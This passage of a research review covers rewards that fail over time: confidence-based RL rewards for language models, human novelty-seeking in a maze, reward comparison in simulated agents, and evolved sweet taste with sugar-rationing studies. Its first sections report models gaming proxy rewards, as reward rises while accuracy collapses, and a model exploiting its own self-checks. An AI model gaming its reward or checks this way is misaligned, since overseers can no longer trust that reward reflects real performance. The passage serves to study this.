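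Both results suggest that training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. He et al. tested this on a small scale with a confidence reward. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and in 22 cases training did not change whether its preferred answer was right. But when they trained it on six problems where it was mostly confident in wrong answers, it began to solve two other problems that it had got wrong.

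### Rise and fall

For their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, using majority vote as the reward. At first the model did at least as well as it did when trained with an answer key. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They compared five rewards and varied four training settings, and nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable settings they found delayed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

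The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole solution, the model wrote very short solutions, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The entropy rewards average over tokens, so the model padded its solutions with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority vote declined more slowly.

He and colleagues ran 600 steps of majority-vote training on problem sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Even training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong did no harm, and scores on two competition tests rose. The researchers suggest that a model can become overconfident about a few problems without changing much elsewhere. Training directly on a small set of test questions, without their answers, is therefore a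 fairly safe use of these rewards.

### Which models last longest

Among models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the version specialised in mathematics and one trained on worked solutions from a stronger model took longest to collapse. The base and instruction-tuned versions reached the maximum majority-vote reward by step 180, meaning they gave the same answer every time they attempted a given problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger base model from another family, collapsed by step 40, but versions of it with further training of any kind collapsed later. Qwen3 models took longer to collapse than Qwen2.5 models.

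He and colleagues used this to test how much a model could gain from ordinary training. Across seven models, those that trained longer without an answer key before collapsing also tended to improve more when trained with one. Measuring the time to collapse required no answer key and less than a fifth of the computing needed for the full training. A model whose most likely answer is often right can benefit from sharpening for longer, and it also produces more right answers for ordinary training to reinforce.

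In two comparisons, the larger model collapsed sooner. Qwen3-1.7B lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B, and a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters outlasted one with 8 billion by about 40 steps. He et al. suspect that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward, but they had tuned the training settings on the 1.7B model, which may have favoured it. Zhao et al. found that their original settings made larger models collapse at the very start of training. After they simplified the instructions, lowered the learning rate and sampled more solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH500. They kept the same reward, so the early collapse does not show that self-certainty suits only small models.

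More training therefore tends to bring on failure, while more knowledge of the subject postpones it. The effect of size is uncertain.

He and colleagues also use these results to argue against the entropy explanation, since their base models started with higher entropy than the versions trained on worked solutions, yet collapsed sooner. But Zhang and colleagues were mostly explaining whether a model improves at first, while He and colleagues were explaining how long the improvement lasts. High entropy may leave more room for an early gain without making the gain last.

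### Why more problems can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of why the number of problems matters. In the simplest version there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's preference on problem $i$ is a score $z_i$, which gives plus a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. If the model samples three answers and rewards the majority, the average push on the score is proportional to

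$$F(z) = p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at $p = 0.5$. Otherwise, it raises the probability of the more likely answer. It is strongest when that probability is about 0.79 and fades as it approaches 1.

The problems also share something. Ding writes each score as

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to one problem and $v$ to all of them. The shared part stands for anything that moves every answer the same way, such as a preference for a particular number.

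If half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, their pushes on $v$ cancel. Suppose chance then tilts all the scores slightly towards plus. While most problems are still undecided ($p$ between 0.21 and 0.79), those leaning towards plus push harder and the others push less, so the tilt grows. Once $p$ is outside that range for most problems, the tilt shrinks.

Two processes are now in a race. Each problem settles on its own answer at a speed proportional to $1/N$, because it gets only a small share of the training. The shared part receives a push from every problem, so the tilt grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$. With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer and the tilt has more time to grow. Above a critical number, it becomes large enough to give every problem the same answer. That number is roughly

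$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the first chance tilt, $a$ is how far the scores start from zero, and $F^*$ is the strongest possible push, about 0.096.

Replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with 2.6 made the formula fit most cases in Ding's simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting probability of 0.62 for the preferred answer, the formula gives a threshold of about 500 problems, compared with 536 in the simulation. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to chance level (50%) while the reward approached its maximum.

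The theory explains why He and colleagues' small sets were safe, and why less certain base models collapse sooner. Ding then tested it on a small Transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The network had to decide which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version built without a shared direction never collapsed, and restoring that direction made it collapse. The theory predicted individual cases less well. Simulations based on measurements of the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though it started with almost no undecided problems, which should have kept it safe. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed in those models.

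Ding also tried rewarding the network for balancing its plus and minus answers across problems. This stopped it from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the sums.

### Using confidence selectively

Recent methods try to get more reliable information out of the model's confidence. Lu and colleagues noticed that an average can hide a great deal. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of the tokens in a solution, accuracy rose quickly and later fell a long way. When they rewarded only the least certain tenth, the model kept more of its early gain. Their method uses the whole range:

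1. It sorts the self-certainty of a solution's tokens from highest to lowest and averages it within several windows along this ranking.
2. It compares each solution with every other solution to the same problem, window by window. A solution wins a comparison if it is ahead in enough windows.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to solutions that beat at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
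4. It leaves out solutions that are too short to compare, and problems whose solutions all receive the same reward.

In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward the solutions with the smallest $\sqrt{T}\,\lVert g \rVert$, where $T$ is the solution's length and $g$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly training on that solution would change the model. The factor $\sqrt{T}$ compensates for the gradient shrinking as solutions get longer. Without it, the model wrote longer and longer solutions and accuracy collapsed. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy in mathematics was 69.8% with this reward, compared with 66.5% for self-certainty.

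Lu and colleagues compared these methods on 12 tests of mathematics and science. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Gradient size | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Selective self-certainty | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
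| Answer key | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The figures for selective self-certainty come from the end of training. For the other rewards, Lu and colleagues picked the best point in the run by checking accuracy on problems with known answers, which a designer without an answer key could not do. This favors the older methods in the comparison. Majority vote did better on Llama, where the gradient reward left the model worse than before training. With the selective method, Qwen3-1.7B's average still fell from 46.6% at its best point to 45.3% at the end.

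He et al. think that lasting improvement will need a reward that depends less on confidence. They tested a task in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Such expressions are hard to find but easy to check, so they had the model check its own and rewarded those it judged correct. Around step 200 its judgements became less accurate as it began to exploit its own checks, but they then recovered, and its real success rate kept rising. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions. The more capable instruction-tuned version provided a more reliable reward on this task. It learned with both wordings, and its success rate rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

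## People who keep exploring a random part of a maze

In the experiments so far, researchers knew the agent's reward because they had written it, but with people they have to infer it from behaviour. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) inferred the reward behind people's curiosity using a maze with a random part, which resembles the television that traps curious programs. In this section, people's capability means their model accuracy, or how well they know the maze, while capability for the simulated learners at the end means learning time.

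### The maze

The maze had 61 states. Participants saw each one as a picture with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to the next picture. Six pictures formed a path to a prize. On each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two traps, from which the only way out was back to the start of the path. The third disk did nothing, except on the fourth picture, where it led at random to one of 50 other pictures, none of which held a prize. On each of those 50, one disk, always in the same position, led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

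The three remaining states were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew that all three existed and had to find a prize five times. They did not know how many pictures there were or how they were connected. For each participant, the software randomly picked one of the prizes to put at the end of the path. The chance of ever getting a different prize there was about one in 100 million.

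The researchers analysed 57 of the 63 participants: 21 who always found 2 francs, 19 who found 3 and 17 who found 4. The shortest route takes five or six clicks, while clicking at random takes about 390 on average.

### How long people kept searching

Everyone had to explore during the first search, and everyone saw the random part at least once, because the first disk a person clicked on the fourth picture always led there. Between the first and second halves of this search, the share of time people spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random part rose by about 14 points. Someone clicking at random would spend only about 3% of clicks in the random part, so people were not choosing aimlessly.

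In the four later searches, people could return to the prize they had found or look for a better one. The smaller their prize, the longer they searched and the more of that time they spent in the random part, with correlations of about −0.5 each. The 2-franc group searched about as long in later rounds as in earlier ones. The data were 3.7 times as likely if search length had no trend as if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no trend, but with only 21 people a slight decline remains possible.

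Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random part, although they already had the best prize. The analysis may understate this behavior. Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of clicks, and three of the four were in the 4-franc group.

The extra searching took more time but didn't reduce people's earnings. Each of the 57 people found the same prize five times and so earned 10, 15 or 20 francs, however long it took.

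### Knowing the way back

To check whether people wandered because they were lost, the researchers gave them a sheet of pictures at the end and asked them to draw the connections. The sheet included the path, the traps, one of the 50 random pictures and one picture that had never appeared. A map's score was the share of the 13 real connections that the person drew, minus the share of 24 false ones. A perfect map scores 1, and random drawing averages 0.

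The 2-, 3- and 4-franc groups averaged about 0.56, 0.51 and 0.44. At least 75% of people drew each connection on the route from the traps to the last picture before the prize, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. About 28% connected the random picture to the fourth picture of the path. Half of these people had never gone directly from one to the other, so they had apparently worked out how the random part was connected.

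Ignorance of the maze therefore probably doesn't explain why the 2-franc group kept exploring, since they searched longest and drew the best maps. Their knowledge of the maze must have improved over the five rounds, yet they did not explore less. The check is weaker for the 4-franc group, who drew the poorest maps, and a few of them may have been lost. People also drew the maps after the fifth search, when they may have known more than they did during the second.

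### Novelty, surprise or information gain

The researchers compared three intrinsic rewards that might explain the exploring. Let $\tilde{p}(s')$ be the share of past clicks that led to picture $s'$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ the person's estimate of how likely disk $a$ on picture $s$ is to lead there. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{novelty}} = -\log \tilde{p}(s'), \qquad r_{\text{surprise}} = -\log p(s' \mid s,a), \qquad r_{\text{info}} = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

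where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the estimates before and after the click.

Suppose someone has explored long enough to know that the random disks lead to all 50 pictures equally often. They learn almost nothing from another click there, so the information gain is close to zero. But the surprise stays at log 50, or 3.9, while a familiar step on the path gives none. If half of all clicks have led to the random part, each picture there accounts for 1% of clicks and has a novelty of 4.6, compared with 2.3 for a path picture that accounts for 10%.

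This kind of novelty depends on shares, so unlike $1/(n+1)$, it does not fade to zero. But a path picture also becomes more novel when the person neglects it. Novelty seekers therefore have much more reason than surprise seekers to leave the random part now and then.

In a 2023 conference poster, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues simulated agents that each pursued only one of these three rewards. The 2-franc group's behaviour resembled that of the novelty-seeking agents, but not that of the other two kinds.

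The 2025 article uses a more flexible model. Each simulated person keeps separate value estimates for money and for the intrinsic reward, learns them through a mix of planning and habit, and chooses using a weighted sum of the estimates. Three versions of the model, each with 27 adjustable numbers, differ only in their intrinsic reward. A fourth has no intrinsic reward and explores only because its initial estimates of the money are optimistic. The researchers fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest.

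Novelty best explained the behaviour of most participants and came first within each prize group. Information gain came second. The novelty model predicted over 40% of choices in the first search and over 60% in the fifth, compared with a third for random guessing. It also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of people's behaviour, such as the time they spent in the random part.

The other versions, based on surprise and information gain, also roughly reproduced several of the main patterns after fitting. One likely reason is that the model allows for forgetting, and a learner that forgets always has something to relearn, so its information gain never quite disappears. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the novelty model as a good summary of thousands of choices, but do not confidently claim that people's minds work this way.

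### A cheap signal for a limited mind?

People may rely on novelty because it is easy to compute. *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, points out that novelty requires only a count of how often each picture has appeared. In this maze, that means about 60 numbers. Information gain requires an estimate of where each disk on each picture leads, which could mean more than 10,000 probabilities (58 pictures, three disks and 61 possible results). If so, people lose time in the random part but save the effort of computing information gain.

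This interpretation fits the general claim about rewards suited to limited agents, but the experiment gives it little direct support. The participants built a map anyway, and the best-fitting model also builds one because it needs a map for planning. Once an agent has a map, relying on novelty saves it much less effort. In an earlier maze experiment by the same group, however, people made little use of their maps for planning, which would restore some of novelty's advantage. Nobody varied how much people could remember or how hard they had to think, and the discussion in the 2025 article does not include this argument.

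Another explanation does not depend on saving effort. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, by Dubey and Griffiths, treats curiosity as a way of choosing what will be most useful to know later. Depending on the environment, the best thing to explore may be something completely new or something half understood. Novelty-seeking could then be a habit from environments where new things were usually worth knowing.

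### Reasons to keep looking

More searching made sense for the 2-franc group. A person who found the 4-franc prize in the second round and returned to it each time would have earned 8 francs more in total. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that continuing to search was economically rational, but they criticize how much of the search people spent in the random part.

That criticism is harder to establish than it looks, because people could not know that the random part held no prize. Seeing all 50 pictures takes about 220 random moves on average, but the median search took fewer than 100 clicks, including the path. In the preprint, Modirshanechi and colleagues also analyse an agent that has no curiosity and seeks only money. If the missing prize is large enough, this agent also stays in the random part and leaves only after enough failures. How many failures should be enough depends on what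 a person believed about the maze, which the researchers did not measure.

The 4-franc group gives cleaner evidence because its members had no money to gain. But they explored less, and only some of them explored at all.

Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that this group resembles people who scroll through endless videos on social media even though they have better things to do, but the experiment did not test this. The maze pictures had no content worth watching, and no company had arranged them to hold people's attention.

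### What habituation and comparison are good for

The novelty model does not explain why a smaller prize led to more searching, because the researchers fitted separate weights to each group. People may have compared their prize with the best one they knew about. A prize of 2 francs is worth −2 when measured against 4 francs, and a prize of 4 is worth 0.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether such comparisons could help a learner. They applied the optimal reward problem to simulated Q-learning agents that look for food on a grid. If $r$ is the designer's reward and $Q(s,a)$ the agent's current estimate, the agent's reward is

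$$R = w_1\, r + w_2\,\big[r - Q(s,a)\big] + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

The second term represents habituation, in which a reward counts for less once the agent expects it. The third compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level $\rho$. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights, with a range of aspiration levels, in 100 versions of each world. The table shows the average food reward over a lifetime for the best agent of each type.

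| World | Plain objective | Habituation | Comparison | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random place after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Agent moves after eating, larger grid | below 103 | below 103 | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because the agent gets a negative reward each time it visits a place without food, which keeps it moving to new places. This penalty works like the negative constant in Sorg's fishing grid, so it can matter only while the agent is still learning.

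Habituation helps when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with the plain objective learns to assign a value of 100 to staying at the food. An aspiration level of 0.95 lowers this value to 5, and adding habituation lowers it to about 1. Suppose the food then moves and the agent waits at the old location, with a learning rate of 0.1. Under the plain objective, the value of staying there is still about 60 after 500 steps. It falls to zero in about 50 steps with the aspiration level alone, and in about 7 with both the aspiration level and habituation.

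### When they become harmful

In the larger grid, where food is hard to find, comparison first helps and later does harm. Dubey and colleagues examined a version in which the agent returns to its starting point after every meal. As it gets better at finding food, it returns to the start more often, and each visit slightly lowers the start's value. Eventually the agent begins to avoid food because eating sends it back there. One agent had learned to take three steps to reach food right next to it. It had behaved normally at step 6,000, but the aversion was visible by step 8,000.

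This is a fairly direct example of the general claim, because the reward becomes harmful as the agent gains experience, even though the reward and the world stay the same. The harm may be temporary. In a world of four places with an exaggerated aspiration level, the agent had learned the right policy by step 20, lost it by step 60 and recovered it by step 100.

Adding habituation prevents the aversion, because once the start has a negative value, a reward of zero there is better than expected. It raised the average from 132 to 145. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life also worked. (Dubey and colleagues write that this did better than adding habituation, but they give the same average for both.)

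The other problems came from the environment rather than from the agent's growing experience. When ten slot machines paid almost equally well, an agent rewarded by comparison earned no more money than one with the plain objective, and its own reward was lower throughout. If that reward stands for happiness, as Dubey and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, the agent was unhappy without any benefit. They did not test this on people.

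When the machines' payouts drifted constantly, an agent with a fixed aspiration level earned less than one with the plain objective (30,880 against 32,220). The best agent, which earned 34,609, started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. After 5,000 steps the level had reached about 26, although the agent had earned only about 7 per step on average. Its own reward had kept falling while it earned more money than any other agent.

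## The taste for sugar in a world of cheap sugar

Dubey and colleagues' simulated agents looked for food because the researchers rewarded them for finding it. People eat partly because food tastes good, and nearly everyone likes sweet food. The taste for sweetness is perhaps the most familiar example of a reward that has persisted after the conditions it suited changed, and writers on AI often use it as an analogy. In the analogy, natural selection is the designer, the number of descendants is the objective, and the pleasure of sweetness is part of the agent's reward. In this section, capability means either how well a person can judge which food is good for them (model accuracy) or how much people can collectively change the food available (power over the environment).

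### What sweetness indicated

In a forest, a sweet taste usually means ripe fruit. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Food Review and Human Taste* (Breslin, 2013) traces human taste to forest-dwelling ancestors who ate mostly fruit and leaves. *Taste responsiveness of Western chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus) to five food-associated saccharides* reports that chimpanzees still get 55% to 75% of their yearly food from fruit. When offered five sugars at equal concentrations, the chimpanzees in that study liked sucrose (table sugar) best and fructose second. Squirrel monkeys, spider monkeys and ruffed lemurs have similar preferences, and people find the same sugars sweetest.

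Cats, which live on meat, have no working receptor for sweetness. *Is sugar as sweet to the palate as seeds are appetizing* attributes the loss to relaxed selection, because a mutation that breaks the receptor does little harm to an animal that does not depend on sugar.

Human babies like sweetness before they have had much chance to learn about food. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* reports that newborns look pleased when they taste sucrose and disgusted when they taste something bitter or sour. A sucrose solution also eases their pain during injections. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* suggests that this liking encourages babies to drink breast milk, which is naturally sweet. Whether experience changes the liking is less clear. In seven of ten intervention studies, exposing babies to sweet tastes had no effect on how much sweet food they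 later ate.

Ancestral foragers could not easily eat too much sugar. Wild ripe fruit contains much less sugar and more fibre than farmed fruit, according to *Flavor in the context of ancestral human diets*. Honey has a far higher concentration of sugar but is hard to get. Men and women among the Hadza of Tanzania, many of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering, rank it as their favourite food. *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* describes how the men often climb tall baobab trees to raid the largest hives of stinging bees.

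The greater honeyguide, a wild bird, leads people such as the Hadza to bees' nests. *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions* (Wood, Pontzer and colleagues, 2014) reports that the birds increased the Hadza's rate of finding nests by 560%. Even so, honey and bee larvae together provide only 11% to 15% of the calories in the Hadza's bush diet, according to *Oral health in transition*. For the Efe of the Congo, the share can reach 80%, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans, the Honey Hunters*.

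### How sugar became cheap

Farming, refining and trade removed most of these obstacles. Growers bred sweeter fruit and planted sugar cane, and people in India learned to turn cane juice into crystals that were easy to store and transport. In medieval Europe sugar was still a luxury that merchants sold alongside spices. Its price fell once European colonists set up plantations in the Americas, where enslaved Africans did the work. In the nineteenth century, factories began to extract sugar from beets as well.

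Historians roughly estimate that people in England consumed an average of about 2 kg of sugar per year in 1700, 8 kg in 1800 and 40 kg in 1900, or about 5, 22 and 110 g a day. The world now produces about 180 million tonnes of sugar a year, or about 60 g a day per person.

The World Health Organization advises people to get less than 10% of their energy from sugar, according to *Prenatal sugar exposure shapes late-life human capital and health*. On a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is less than 50 g. Britain's recommendation is stricter, and only 9% of children and 19% of adults there meet it, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*.

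### Why selection would favour a taste for food

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that an agent that understood perfectly how its actions affect its chances of having descendants would do best to want only descendants and work out for itself what to eat. Sorg and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about unlimited agents given the designer's objective.

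Real people are far from this ideal. Nobody can learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births, or use a lifetime of plenty to judge how likely a famine is next year. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more. Building in an understanding of why carrots are good for people would take a vastly longer series of mutations.

The model has a single decision, such as whether to eat something. The agent survives and reproduces with probability $p$ if it eats and $q$ if it doesn't, and it has only imperfect signals of $p$ and $q$. Reproducing is worth 1 to the agent, and eating is worth an extra $y$, the weight of the built-in liking, whatever happens next.

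Let $\Delta = p - q$ be the true benefit of eating, and $\delta$ the agent's estimate of that benefit. The agent eats if

$$y + \delta > 0$$

Provided that higher estimates never go with lower true benefits on average, the weight that leads to the most successes satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

When $\delta = -y$, the agent is undecided. If eating were the better choice on average in such cases, a slightly stronger liking would make the agent eat in more of them and succeed more often. So at the best weight, eating and not eating are equally good on average when the agent is undecided.

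The best weight therefore corrects the agent's mistakes about the benefit of food, rather than measuring how valuable food is. An agent that always judged the benefit correctly would need no liking for food, however much it depended on food to survive. Only mistakes in close decisions matter, because a small change in the weight doesn't affect other decisions.

In the model, the agent must interpret all its signals by the same rule. If selection could fit a separate, correct rule to every situation, it could improve the agent's beliefs without changing its tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any brain must use far fewer rules than there are situations.

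The SFU seminar abstract *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* gives a related explanation that doesn't involve biased judgement. Food has proved good over evolutionary history, and the individual knows where to find it. An agent that likes food and uses its local knowledge can then make the best choice.

### What better information does to the best weight

In Samuelson and Swinkels' first example, the average true benefit rises in a straight line with the agent's estimate:

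$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = t] = a + bt$$

Setting this to zero at $t = -y$ gives $y = a/b$. The slope $b$ measures how reliable the agent's estimates are. If one meal looks 0.1 better than another, it is actually $0.1b$ better on average.

To see the effect of information alone, suppose that the agent's estimates are right on average and that the average benefit of eating is $m$. The line must then pass through the point where both are $m$, so $m = a + bm$. This gives $a = (1-b)m$, and the best weight is

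$$y = \frac{1-b}{b}\,m$$

If eating raises the chance of success by 0.1 on average, the best weights are as follows:

| Reliability of the estimates ($b$) | Best weight on eating ($y$) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0 |

An agent with perfect information needs no liking for food, but one with poor information needs a strong liking because it is usually wrong when it thinks a meal is a bad idea.

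Suppose selection has fitted the weight of 0.4 to an agent whose estimates have a reliability of 0.2, and the estimates then become perfect. The agent will eat a meal it knows will lower its chance of success by 0.3, because the liking outweighs the loss. It still does better than an agent that always eats, since it refuses meals that would lower its chance of success by more than 0.4. But an equally well informed agent with no liking for food would do better than either, because it would refuse every harmful meal. This is the simplest case of the general claim, and the capability that grows is model accuracy.

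The best weight also depends on the environment. If food becomes so plentiful that another meal lowers the chance of success by 0.1 on average, then $m$ is −0.1. At a reliability of 0.5, the best weight falls from 0.1 to −0.1, even though the agent's judgement has not improved.

Another of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples shows what happens if only part of the agent's information improves. Not eating leads to success one time in six, but the agent's signal about this is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance of success after eating is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability $\gamma$ the agent sees this chance exactly, and otherwise it sees another random number. The best weight follows in three steps:

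1. When the agent is undecided, its signal about eating is $y$ lower than its signal about not eating. The signal about eating is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $1-y$, so it averages $(1-y)/2$.
2. With probability $\gamma$ the signal is accurate, and otherwise the true chance averages 1/2. Together these give an average of $(1-\gamma y)/2$.
3. Setting this equal to 1/6 gives $y = 2/(3\gamma)$.

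If $\gamma$ is at most 2/3, the best weight is 1 or more and the agent always eats. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the best weight is 0.83, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is 0.67. The best weight never falls to zero because the agent still knows nothing about the danger of not eating and, on average, underestimates it.

Better information usually reduces the weight, but Samuelson and Swinkels also found an exception. In one pair of situations, the agent needed no weight where its information was relatively poor, but a negative weight where its information was relatively good. The result depends on which mistakes remain in the close decisions.

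Samuelson and Swinkels also use the model to explain temptation, such as why cashews are hard to resist on a coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. They suggest that people judge more reliably how to get food, for example whether a hunt is too dangerous, than whether to eat the food in front of them. It would then help if seeing uneaten food made people feel worse, because this would push them to eat what is at hand without also pushing them into dangerous hunts. People now feel the same push whenever they see sweets in a shop.

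This shows how a taste for food could have evolved, but the examples use invented probabilities, and nobody has estimated $b$ or $m$ for ancestral humans.

### Two trials of processed food

Much of the sugar people now eat comes in ultra-processed food, industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested the effect of such food on 20 adults living in a hospital research unit. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice the calories they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals on the two diets contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre.

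People ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other. The gap in intake narrowed a little but was still 459 kcal a day in the second week.

A stronger reward from sweetness doesn't seem to explain this. People ate about 93 g of sugar a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 g on the unprocessed one. They also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. Hall and colleagues discuss three other explanations:

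- **Energy density.** Leaving out drinks, the ultra-processed food contained about 85% more calories per gram.
- **Eating speed.** People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer, so they may have taken in more before they felt full. Those whose speed differed most between the diets also tended to differ most in how much they ate (a correlation of 0.45).
- **Protein.** People ate the same amount of protein on both diets, but it made up 14% of the calories on offer in one and 15.6% in the other. Someone who eats until they have had 350 kcal of protein needs 2,500 kcal of the first diet and about 2,240 of the second. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the difference.

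None of the three requires a liking for sugar, although all of them may involve other evolved signals to stop eating. The ultra-processed ingredients also cost less, at $106 a week for 2,000 kcal a day compared with $151.

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial in England, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. They gave 55 overweight or obese adults, nine in ten of them women, the food for two diets, each lasting eight weeks. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating, but one was ultra-processed and the other minimally processed.

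People lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed diet, but triglycerides, another blood fat, fell more on the minimally processed one.

So ultra-processed food doesn't always make people gain weight, at least when someone else chooses it to fit the guidelines and delivers it. Before the trial, participants got two thirds of their calories from such food, and few of their diets met the guidelines. They also found the minimally processed diet harder to keep to. Of the 12 who dropped out, ten did so on that diet and none on the ultra-processed one. Participants rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower too, so taste may matter more outside a hospital than Hall and colleagues' result suggests.

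### When Britain stopped rationing sugar

Neither trial changed the supply of sugar, but Britain did in 1953, when it ended the rationing that had begun during the Second World War. The ration had been about 8 ounces of sugar a week and 12 ounces of sweets a month, or about 43 g a day in total. *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average adult's sugar consumption rose from 41 g a day in early 1953 to about 80 g by the third quarter of 1954.

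People ate nearly twice as much sugar once they were allowed to buy it, though their tastes and ability to plan could not have changed much in 18 months. This is the clearest evidence here that people already had a strong liking for sugar and that limited supply had kept them from eating more.

*Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life* (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, 2024) compares people born slightly before rationing ended with people born slightly after, using data from UK Biobank, a health study of half a million volunteers. Rationing early in life lowered the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 35% and delayed its onset by four years. It lowered the risk of high blood pressure by about 20% and delayed its onset by two years. Rationing during pregnancy alone accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk.

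Zheng and colleagues applied the same method to heart disease and stroke in 63,433 people. Those exposed to rationing in the womb and for at least their first year had a 20% lower rate of cardiovascular disease and a 31% lower rate of stroke than those never exposed to it.

More follow-ups appeared in 2026. *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity* (Gracner, Boone and colleagues) found that, without rationing, people with a high genetic risk of obesity were three times as likely to be obese as people with a low risk, and that rationing up to the age of two narrowed this gap by 40%. *Early-life sugar rationing, brain aging, and long-term neurodegenerative and psychiatric health outcomes* found a 27% lower risk of dementia and a 20% lower risk of anxiety among people who had experienced rationing early in life.

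*Dietary sugar exposure in early life* found that the people who had lived under rationing longest liked sweet food less as adults. If early sugar caused the difference, how rewarding people find sweetness is partly set in childhood, and cheap sugar makes people like sweet food more as well as increasing the supply. That explanation fits poorly with the intervention studies, in which early sweetness had no effect, but those studies followed children over much shorter periods.

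### Was it the sugar?

A reward for sweetness can explain these results only if sugar caused them. In *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, Cirillo (2026) raises several objections to a further study, which linked rationing to lower rates of cancer. The government had relaxed the rules in stages, so household sugar consumption had already reached about 63 g a day before September 1953, the date that separates the two groups. Babies did have sugar allowances, though at first for their mothers' benefit, and the state's dried milk came with instructions to add sugar. Consumption of other foods also changed, and households consumed 12.6% more fat in the year after the cutoff than in the year before.

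In *Reply to Cirillo*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) reran their cancer analysis with earlier cutoffs, and the results hardly changed. Each extra six months under rationing was still associated with lower rates of five cancers, from 8% lower for breast cancer to 26% lower for liver cancer. For three of the five, the data departed from a straight line, so the effect was not steady. Zhu and Zhang also found that Cirillo had mixed up units in some of his food figures. The corrected figures show a small fall in fruit and vegetables instead of a rise, but the increase in fat is unchanged.

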